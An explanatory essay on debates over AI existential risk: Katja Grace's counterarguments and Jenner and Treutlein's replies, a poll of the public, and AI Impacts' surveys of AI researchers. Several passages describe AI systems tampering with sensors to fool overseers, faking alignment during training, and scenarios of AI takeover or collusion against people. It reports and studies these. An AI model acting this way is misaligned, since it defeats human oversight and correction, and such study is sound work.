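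If this gap matters, superintelligent systems would pursue imperfect copies of human goals. Events would move much faster than before, but no one could tell from an agent's intentions alone whether it was an AI or a person.

Jenner and Treutlein agree that some small errors are harmless. Suppose an AI system's valuation of every possible outcome is within ε of the true human valuation. The system picks outcome a, which it ranks highest, while b is really the best outcome for people. Then:

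true value of a ≥ AI's value of a − ε ≥ AI's value of b − ε ≥ true value of b − 2ε

The loss is at most 2ε, so if ε is small, the future is nearly as good as it could be.

But they expect training to produce a system that is almost exactly right in ordinary situations and badly wrong in a few unusual ones. Their example is an AI system that tampers with every sensor people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. If people reward what looks good to them, the tampering earns the same reward as real success. Grace had suggested that more data shrinks the gap between trained and intended values. That is true of ordinary mistakes, but more data of the same kind wouldn't correct this one.

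This exchange seems mostly settled, but nobody has established whether a superhuman system would make small errors everywhere, which are tolerable, or large errors in rare situations, which may not be.

Grace also acknowledges a danger that could defeat her argument. A system might understand that it is in training and pretend to share its developers' goals until it is free to act on its real ones, which could be almost anything. She argues that the remaining difference in values could be very small if developers avoid such deception, but she doesn't argue that deception is unlikely. Jenner and Treutlein expect it to be a big problem without specific countermeasures, but are unsure how hard those would be to find.

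### Faces and values

Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, because a future that lacks just one part of it could be worthless. For example, an AI system with every human value except a dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever.

Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But a child who draws a face from memory leaves out the nose, while a program that has learned from many photographs almost never does. Someone writing down human values from memory might likewise leave out boredom, but AI systems that learn from examples should make much smaller mistakes. In the scenario she describes, they easily end up with values close to hers and eventually create something about as good as the best possible utopia.

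Nate Soares answered that he would be impressed when the image an AI system rates most face-like looks human. His point was that producing a typical example is different from searching for the highest score. The image that a face detector rates highest out of all possible images usually doesn't look like a face, because the search finds the detector's mistakes. A superhuman planner searching for the plan that scores highest by its values could similarly find the mistakes in those values. Jenner and Treutlein add that developers have plenty of real faces to train on but no examples of superhuman plans.

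Other readers thought Soares had chosen the wrong test. One pointed out that the most typical image from a face generator is a normal face. Another expected that an image designed to excite the brain's face detectors as much as possible would be eerie too, yet people recognize faces well enough. A third said that someone who wants a good relationship doesn't look for whatever would most strongly trigger their idea of one. An AI system might similarly act on its values without searching for extreme cases that satisfy them.

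The faces example is good evidence that AI can learn a complicated human concept, but it doesn't show what happens when a powerful system optimizes for that concept. People are also much better at judging faces than at judging which plans will turn out well, so they could approve training examples that look wonderful but are awful.

Language models have since strengthened the part of Grace's point about learning. One participant in *Dialogue*, a debate about whether goodness is a natural concept that AI can discover, proposes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models came to understand what it means to be good rather than just mirroring human values. Even if this is right, a system can understand what people want without being motivated by it, as Jenner and Treutlein warned.

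### Short-term goals

Taking over the universe is only worth the trouble for a system that cares about the distant future. Grace points out that a player who mainly wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to build AI that does. She describes a world where AI lacks such long-term goals as much like the present one, but with cleverer short-term thinking.

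Jenner and Treutlein reply that a goal only a few years away leaves an AI system enough time to take over the world if it can do so within one year, and they think it would need less. This depends on how powerful the system is, so it doesn't settle the matter for weaker ones. The Hugging Face breach shows that even a goal as short-term as a test score can lead to serious misbehavior. But taking over the world is a much larger task than breaking into one company, so a short deadline is more likely to rule it out.

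### Whether AI could overpower humanity

Grace thinks individual intelligence explains less of humans' dominance over other animals than people often claim. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge that people have accumulated and shared, and from institutions that help them work together.

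We therefore shouldn't expect an AI system slightly smarter than any person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A somewhat superhuman system would probably do best by selling its work, and the money would go to its owners. But Grace thinks AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating with each other, so under this model of human success they could be in an even stronger position. The model is mainly a reason to doubt that one slightly superhuman system would take over quickly.

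She lists several other things that could limit AI's advantage:

- People will have AI tools. An AI artist in late 2022 would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist using the image generators of 2022.
- People may not trust AI agents. If nobody can verify what a system wants, employers may give important jobs to people with simpler tools.
- There may be little headroom, meaning room to do better than people already do. No machine can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, forks are already nearly as good as they can be, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather.
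- Other advantages may matter more than intelligence. Elephants don't rule gnats, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.
- Taking over may not be worth the cost. Grace wants a good romance, and control of the universe would help a little, but trying to get it would be a ridiculous way to find one.
- AI may supply only a tiny share of the world's thinking at first, and it may spend most of that on the work people give it.

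In one world she imagines, superb AI prosecutors face superb AI defense lawyers, and trials turn out much as before. In another, AI systems can't own property or vote, and everyone knows they want power for pointless ends. But they are very persuasive, so there is a constant risk that people will give them power out of sympathy.

Jenner and Treutlein mainly reply that these are only reasons to expect a delay. Grace asks about AI slightly more capable than a person, but developers won't stop there, so the relevant question is whether some later system could overpower humanity. Groups may be more powerful than individuals, and tools may help people, but there will eventually be groups of AI systems, and they will use tools too. This is a correct criticism of the three-step case, and an argument about the long run should be stated in those terms.

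However, it doesn't show that a takeover will happen. A commenter pointed out that the level of ability needed to take over the world keeps rising. In the sixteenth century, the Spanish began their conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers. A much smaller modern force could probably have done the same, yet a single modern soldier can't take over even a small city today, because everyone else has modern weapons too. People will likewise get better at controlling AI, and may use some AI systems to keep others in check.

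Jenner and Treutlein agreed that their reply hadn't dealt with this well. They suggested three ways the balance could still fail: AI systems might cooperate against people, takeoff might be too fast for society to adapt, or people might keep legal ownership of the economy but find it harder and harder to get what they want from it. The commenter doubted that the last outcome would be worse than life today but agreed that it could waste much of humanity's potential. This exchange is the least settled, and the answer depends on takeoff speed and how well AI systems can supervise one another.

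Recent evidence affects some of the items on Grace's list. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on AI agents for research, so distrust has not kept agents out of sensitive work. People working with AI still have an advantage on longer tasks, where OpenAI's agents often need human help.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests there was plenty of headroom in mathematics. Soares had made a similar argument about biology. Ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells, show that matter can do things far beyond current engineering. Neither example is much evidence about headroom in persuasion or military strategy, which matter more for taking power.

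The amount of AI labor could also grow abruptly. Chan and colleagues estimate how much research OpenAI's computers could do with an expert-level system. The amount is far more than would be possible in Grace's scenario, where AI labor is scarce, but the estimate doesn't show that any of this labor would go toward seizing power.

Her evidence about IQ is weaker than it looks. One reader noted that IQ measures general intelligence, while success in a field depends heavily on particular skills. Elected politicians may be only slightly smarter than average but are presumably far better at politics. An AI system that was superhuman at politics would have the skills needed to succeed in it.

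Grace also knew of no strong reason to expect AI's abilities to grow very fast at around human level. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* argues that many of her gaps depend on whether one expects such growth. People who expect an intelligence explosion will also expect systems that rewrite themselves, optimize extremely hard for their flawed goals and soon surpass human tools. Most of the gaps will seem plausible to those who don't expect an explosion. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues for faster progress, disputing claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its rate of progress is strictly limited.

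### Corporations

Grace's last objection is that the argument proves too much. She rewrote it with "corporation" in place of "AI system", and most of it still worked. Corporations pursue goals that differ from human welfare, and a large one can do far more than any individual. Corporations cause problems, but few people expect them to end humanity.

Perhaps corporations are safe because they consist of people, or because they aren't smart or consistent enough to be dangerous. Grace answers that the argument about AI should then mention these conditions, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

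Jenner and Treutlein say the difference is that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than all of humanity. Each corporation employs a small share of the world's people, and its employees only partly agree with one another and are hard to coordinate. AI systems could be much more numerous and work together much more closely. This seems a good enough answer to the comparison, but in giving it they accept Grace's criticism, because the argument now depends on an explicit claim about how far AI's abilities can grow.

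Another reader questioned whether corporations are harmless, since they are building AI. If AI destroys humanity, someone who warned against inventing corporations five hundred years ago will have been right.

### How the gaps affect the overall probability

All three steps have to hold, so it is hard to be very confident in the conclusion. To illustrate with numbers that aren't Grace's, if each step has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion has about a 51% chance (0.8³). For the conclusion to be 90% likely, each step would have to be about 97% likely. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a related case with six premises, each of which would have to be more than 98% likely to reach the same 90%.

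This calculation assumes that the steps describe the only route to disaster. One reader suggested working in the other direction, by asking whether humanity is permanently safe in each of Grace's imagined worlds and, if not, what would still have to go right. By Grace's own account, humanity is not permanently safe in several of them. In one, AI systems stay weak because they lack rights and good positions, but she says they might take power in the long run. The reader thought the resulting list of obstacles could make catastrophe seem overwhelmingly likely, and put the chance at 80%.

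Both methods can mislead. Splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the estimated risk, while listing more obstacles to safety tends to raise it. The obstacles may also share a few causes, such as fast takeoff, so solving one problem could remove several of them.

In 2024, AI Impacts described the argument as "suggestive but not watertight" and gave its conclusion a "non-negligible" probability. The argument assumes that nobody makes a special effort to reduce the risk, so its conclusion is about what would happen by default and isn't a forecast.

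### Ten arguments instead of one

People also worry about existential risk from AI for reasons other than the three-step case. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) lists replies to each argument it presents.

| Argument | Reasoning | A reply from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | Very capable AI systems will pursue goals that are bad for people | Corporations seem to fit the same argument |
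| Second species | People dominate other animals through superior abilities, so AI with better abilities will dominate people | Elephants don't clearly dominate beetles |
| Loss of control via inferiority | AI will make better decisions, so people will leave most decisions to it | People already use far superior software without losing power |
| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make real choices | AI may help people take part faster |
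| Human non-alignment | AI will let some people create a future that others find catastrophic | Human values may be fairly similar after reflection |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them | People may not use such technologies even if they have them |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work, so they may do unexpected harm on a large scale | The harm may be too small to threaten humanity |
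| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that can leave everyone worse off | AI's effect on competition is unclear |
| Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, which tend to bring large risks | Producing electricity has large effects too |
| Expert opinion | Researchers and forecasters often give a substantial chance of extinction or similar | They have no proven skill at forecasting so far ahead |

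The three-step case is only the first row of the table, so its gaps don't affect some of the other arguments. The argument from catastrophic tools doesn't require AI to have any goals, because a person could misuse a weapon that AI helped to invent. The argument from human non-alignment applies even if AI does exactly what its owner wants. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gives the example of a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian who agree about most policies today. With unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the world with pleasure-producing machines, the deep ecologist might return it to nature, and the Christian might build magnificent churches. Each might consider the others' choices a terrible loss.

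Several of the ten arguments describe the same disaster in different terms, so they can't simply be added together. A reader of the AI Impacts blog complained that the list doesn't distinguish arguments that a catastrophe is possible from arguments that it is likely. A commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* was worried about AI but thought none of the ten explained that worry very well.

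### Testing the arguments on the public

Grace and Young wondered whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to persuade other people. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll.

Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. Ten of the arguments are in the table. The eleventh was a control, which had the same introduction about threats to humanity but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music.

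In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate started at 24% (the median was 11%) and rose by about 1.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the arguments persuade people. About 175 people changed their answer, and if each had been equally likely to move up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur roughly 7% of the time.

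In the first poll, which included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. When the team removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. The two versions ran in separate rounds, so the comparison isn't a proper experiment, but it suggests that a few short objections can outweigh an argument for readers who are new to it. A commenter proposed adding a response to each objection to see whether the effect would disappear.

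The control, an argument about AI making music, ranked surprisingly high, as the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, though it was third from the bottom at raising estimates. All eleven had average ratings between 2 and 3. One reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that the control rated well because it is a good argument that AI will make music. The question didn't specify what conclusion the argument was supposed to support.

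The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. They gave lower starting estimates when they chose from buttons, perhaps because the "less than 1%" option made small answers seem more acceptable. With a slider they changed their estimates more often, probably because it was hard to select the same number twice.

Arguments about human processes getting out of control (human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and speed) did best at raising estimates, followed by arguments about dangerous AI agents, including the three-step case. If the groups were equal in size, only about 45 people saw each argument and about 16 of them changed their answer, so the order could easily differ in another poll.

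The argument from expert opinion did worst, even though advocates use it constantly in public. Readers suggested that this was probably because the text said experts put the risk at about 5%. Many participants had started with a higher estimate, so agreeing with the experts meant lowering it. Participants may therefore have understood the argument and responded sensibly to it.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a larger test, also reports that extinction is hard to campaign on. Existential risk was the weakest of the themes tried on 1,063 people, in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. The test measured what moves people to act, so it doesn't show whether the arguments are sound.

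Specialists often don't know the arguments well either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried have more reason to learn them.

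## The surveys of AI researchers and their results

The last of Grace and Young's ten arguments, from expert opinion, depends heavily on AI Impacts' own surveys. Grace led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time she and her colleagues asked people who publish at leading AI venues when machines will match human workers and how that will turn out.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", reports the 2024 results. The subtitle suggests that the expected dates for advanced AI have moved earlier again. The project's website calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be a mistake, since 2,778 people answered the previous one.

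The 2023 figures are still widely used. The April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites them as the main survey estimate of when AI will match people at every task. They were also published in a long peer-reviewed paper. But they record what researchers thought back in October 2023.

### Who took part

For the first two surveys, AI Impacts invited authors from two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the people who had published there the year before, because another survey team was using the other half of the addresses. It got 738 responses, a response rate of 17%.

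The 2023 survey added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The new venues hardly changed the main forecast. The dates for human-level AI given by people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and by those who hadn't were within about three months of each other.

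The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to accept. The team offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded much more often, so the team offered everyone $50 or an equivalent gift to charity, and also sent everyone several reminders.

The survey took a median of 16 minutes because each respondent saw only some of the questions. Software assigned most questions to a random 5 to 50% of respondents. For example, each person estimated dates for four of 39 tasks, so each task has about 250 answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, although some readers have taken low numbers like this to mean that people skipped questions.

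Random assignment also let the team try different wordings. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and supplied the years, and the other half were given years and supplied the probabilities. The second format tends to produce later forecasts. The questions have barely changed since 2016, so the team can compare one survey with the next.

### Publication

The first survey appeared as a preprint, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the next year in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Grace notes that it was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. AI Impacts published the 2022 results on its website. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released the 2023 results in January 2024 as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues that also covers the 2022 survey appeared in the *Journal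 of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. Grace defends releasing results before journal publication, arguing that journals are slow and surveys about AI go out of date.

A few of the reported numbers are inconsistent, but the differences are small compared with the disagreement among the respondents. In 2022 the project gave 2059 as the main forecast for human-level AI, then revised it to 2060 after improving its code and data cleaning. The journal paper gives the 2016 forecast for the automation of all jobs as 2136 in one place and 2138 in another.

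In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Weinstein-Raun announces the project's second analysis of the 2023 data and credits it to Tom Adamczewski, who improved on the original methods.

### From three guesses to one forecast

To forecast a milestone, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, averages the curves, and takes the forecast from the average curve.

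Suppose one respondent thinks there is a 10% chance of human-level AI within 5 years, a 50% chance within 17 and a 90% chance within 39. (This person is invented, as is the next.) The team uses a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and level off toward 100%. Two numbers fix each curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time. A shape of 2 and a scale of 10 years suit this respondent well:

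chance within t years = 1 − (1 + t/10) × e^(−t/10)

The curve gives 9% at 5 years, 51% at 17 and 90% at 39. It also gives values for years not included in the questions, such as 26% at 10 years.

A second, more skeptical respondent answers 27, 84 and 194 years. The same formula fits if 50 replaces 10 in both places. The team would then average the two curves at every date:

| Years from the survey | First respondent | Second respondent | Average |
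|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2% | 14% |
| 17 | 51% | 5% | 28% |
| 34 | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| 84 | over 99% | 50% | 75% |

The combined forecast reaches 50% after 34 years, which is neither person's own date and is well before the midpoint of their two dates, about 50 years. So the year people quote from these surveys is the year when the average curve crosses 50%, and a typical respondent may not have named it.

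At ten years, nearly all of the average comes from the first respondent. The early part of a combined forecast therefore depends mostly on the respondents who expect AI soonest, and the date when the forecast reaches 10% can be close even if most respondents think the milestone is far away.

The team also had to clean the answers. It changed "2033" to 10 when the question asked for a number of years. It removed answers in which the probability of having reached a milestone fell over time, which is impossible. In 2023 it replaced "never" with 100 million years, so that an answer from someone who thinks a milestone is impossible still lowers the average probability.

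### When AI will match people

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that they can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude jobs in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. For HLMI, respondents also assume that no major disaster interrupts science.

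| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the next survey. The 50% date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier in those fourteen months. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time, which may have contributed to these shifts, but the survey included no question about why forecasts had changed.

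The change since 2016 is less dramatic. The 10% dates for both milestones were slightly later in 2023 than in 2016, and the 50% date for FAOL had moved 26 years later before moving earlier again. Forecasts for most of the tasks in the 2016 survey had also moved later.

The forecasts for HLMI and FAOL have been more than sixty years apart in each of these three surveys, even though the two sound almost the same. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ so much.

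Respondents also disagreed widely with one another. One of the few clear patterns was that those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents.

The team also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking people how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then extending that progress at a constant rate. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years that people gave for HLMI when asked directly. This should be an overestimate for a typical area, because 60% of respondents thought progress in theirs had sped up during their careers and only 17% thought it had slowed. But no one knows how many areas have to reach human level before AI can do everything.

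### Particular tasks and jobs

The 39 tasks are more concrete. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. In 2023 the combined forecast gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The dates given here are for a 50% chance.

| Task | Forecast made in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Build a website that handles payments, from scratch | by 2028 |
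| Fake a new song by a particular artist well enough to fool experienced listeners | by 2028 |
| Download and fine-tune an open language model | by 2028 |
| Replicate a machine learning paper | about 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | about 2040 |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write the paper | about 2042 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | about 2045 |
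| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2050 |

Of all 39 tasks, respondents expected the last two, both in mathematics, to take the longest.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks included in both and later for the other 11, and the average shift was only one year. Oddly, the forecast for HLMI moved much further. Researchers seem to have changed their minds less about what AI would do next than about how long the rest would take, though people may find it easier to move a distant date by a decade than a near one.

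Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could take over four jobs: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. All four estimated dates were earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one. Respondents also named an existing job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, which includes work like their own, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56.

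### Whether there will be an intelligence explosion

Three of the questions bear directly on the dispute about takeoff. In the first, respondents read an argument that AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, once it does nearly all research and development, and that this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast within five years. They then say how likely the argument is to be broadly correct.

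When asked how likely the argument was to be right, the median respondent in 2022 and 2023 answered "about even" (41 to 60%). That can be the median even if most respondents chose other answers. In 2016, when the median was the same, only 21% chose that answer, while 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be right and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

The speedup in the question is very large by the standards of AI Impacts' historical work. At ten times the old pace, after a little over 13 months technology would be ten years ahead of its earlier trend.

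The other two questions are about what happens after HLMI. These are the median probabilities from 2023:

| Outcome | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at every profession | 10% | 60% |

Only the last figure was different in 2016, when it was 50%. The typical researcher thus expected AI to transform technology eventually but probably not immediately, which is closer to Christiano's view of takeoff than to Yudkowsky's.

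A weakness of that reading is that an intelligence explosion might begin years before HLMI, in which case a question about the two years after HLMI would miss its start. HLMI includes every physical task as well as every mental one, so AI could automate most AI research before then, while people were still better at wiring houses.

Answers to a separate question give some support to the doubters. The team asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress most and, according to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it least. If computing power matters more than researchers do, millions of automated researchers would achieve less than their number suggests. Whitfill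 and Wu examined this same bottleneck. The survey evidence for it is slight, though, because so many people answered 0% or 100% that the team suspected some had misunderstood the question.

### How good or bad the outcome will be

All respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely bad outcome. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely good one.

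Nearly everyone also answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or the period.

| Question in 2023 | Median answer | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an extremely bad effect in the long run | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 5% | 47% |
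| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

News reports often summarize these results as a 5% chance of extinction. This overstates them, because respondents could also count a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over their lives. AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't separate the two outcomes and that some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction.

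The median probability given to the extremely bad outcome has been 5% since 2016. The median for the extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there. Between 2022 and 2023, the average for the extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. In the same fourteen months, researchers came to expect HLMI much sooner but became, if anything, slightly less afraid of it.

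Most respondents also worried more about other harms than about extinction. When the team listed eleven harmful scenarios for the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The next two, both at 73%, were dangerous groups using AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations. The answers don't show whether people rated a scenario highly because they thought it likely or because they thought it would be terrible.

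In 2023 the team added questions about what AI systems will be like. Respondents judged how likely it was that at least some leading systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median below "even chance". This matters to the basic case for existential risk, which depends on systems seeking control, although a few such systems would be enough to cause trouble. Asked about 2028, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices.

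### Safety research and the pace of progress

Researchers agreed most about safety research, which the survey defines as work mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI rather than making it more capable. In 2023, 70% thought society should give it more priority, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022, so most of the increase came before ChatGPT was released. The team gave half of the respondents an extra example about reducing bias in AI, in case people had different ideas of what safety research includes, but it made no difference.

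Researchers generally supported work on AI safety but did not treat one of its central problems as especially urgent. AI Impacts gave respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally didn't think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. The survey also found that 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Evidently, some researchers thought there was something to worry about but that the public worried about the wrong things.

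They were much more divided about speed. The team asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred rate | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more people wanted faster progress (39%) than slower (35%), and only one in twenty wanted a drastic slowdown.

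In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. That question covered only the most advanced systems, whereas AI Impacts asked about AI progress everywhere, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure a change in opinion. Still, support for slowing down looks considerably stronger than it did in 2023, which fits the statements that employees of the leading companies signed over the summer.

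## How far the survey answers can be trusted

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. The reported risks are too high if researchers who worry about AI were more likely to respond than their colleagues, and too low if they were less likely to.

The survey's 15% response rate is ordinary for its size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% but predicts only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The respondents could still be unrepresentative, so the team looked up public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't.

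| Group | Likelihood of responding, compared with average | How the group's answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| People in industry | 61% | Same 5% median for extinction or similar as academics |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, good or bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | No significant difference in dates for HLMI |
| People who studied in Asia | 84% | Earlier dates for HLMI and a higher median (10%) for extinction or similar |

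The shortage of people who studied in Asia probably made AI seem slightly further off and less risky than a complete survey would have.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes objections from three researchers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey, as she generally does with requests for work from strangers. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people and people who are keen to be heard. The citation figures support her suspicion about junior people. She also objected that the team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Comparing people within the invited group can't show how much that omission affected the results.

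Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and he disliked having to assume that HLMI will exist. That assumption is part of the question about the long-run effects of HLMI but not of the three questions about extinction, which had similar medians. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

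Grace answered the critics in an AI Impacts FAQ in October 2025. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few could have quit partway through in protest. In 2022 she had sent the invitation under different logos, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic difference in the response rate.

Her best argument concerns respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability for extinction or a similar outcome was also 5%, and they are very unlikely to have taken part because of a long-standing fear of AI. This is a good answer to the worry that the survey attracted enthusiasts, but it is weaker against the worry that skeptics dropped out, as Dietterich did after looking at the questions.

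One figure in the preprint seems to support the critics but is probably a mistake. According to that figure, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Elsewhere the preprint gives 5% as the median answer of people who had thought more about it, and the two figures can't both be right if they describe the same group.

### How far selection could move the results

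A short calculation, which is not AI Impacts' own, shows how much selection could matter. Suppose people above some level of concern are k times as likely to respond as everyone else. If they make up a share s of the respondents, their share of everyone invited is:

s / (s + k × (1 − s))

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, 38% gave at least 10%, and about 10% gave at least 25%. The table shows what those shares would be among everyone invited.

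| How much likelier concerned people are to respond (k) | At least 5% | At least 10% | At least 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 58% | 38% | 10% |
| 1.5 times | 48% | 29% | 7% |
| 2 times | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 3 times | 31% | 17% | 4% |

The median falls below 5% once k passes about 1.4. A k of 1.4 is a fairly small effect, similar in size to the differences in response between demographic groups, so the exact median could easily change.

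Grace's figures also put a rough limit on how much people like Dietterich could have affected the results. She reports that about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them would have given less than 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would drop just below 5%. This assumption is extreme, because they could see at most three pages and only the third mentioned extinction.

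Grace says one purpose of the survey is to test the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. Even if concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond, the claim would still be false, because one in six researchers would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

### Similar questions with very different answers

Selection can't explain why respondents expected HLMI in 2047 but not FAOL until 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every job.

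The gap is just as clear in the raw answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance.

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons:

- Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that no major disruption interrupts science. To explain the whole gap, respondents would have to expect disruption to prevent automation in about 14 of every 15 cases where it would otherwise happen (30% down to 2%). This seems far too many for a group that mostly expects good outcomes.
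- Respondents considered particular jobs just before giving a date for FAOL. Thinking about surgeons and other hard cases may have made full automation seem further away.
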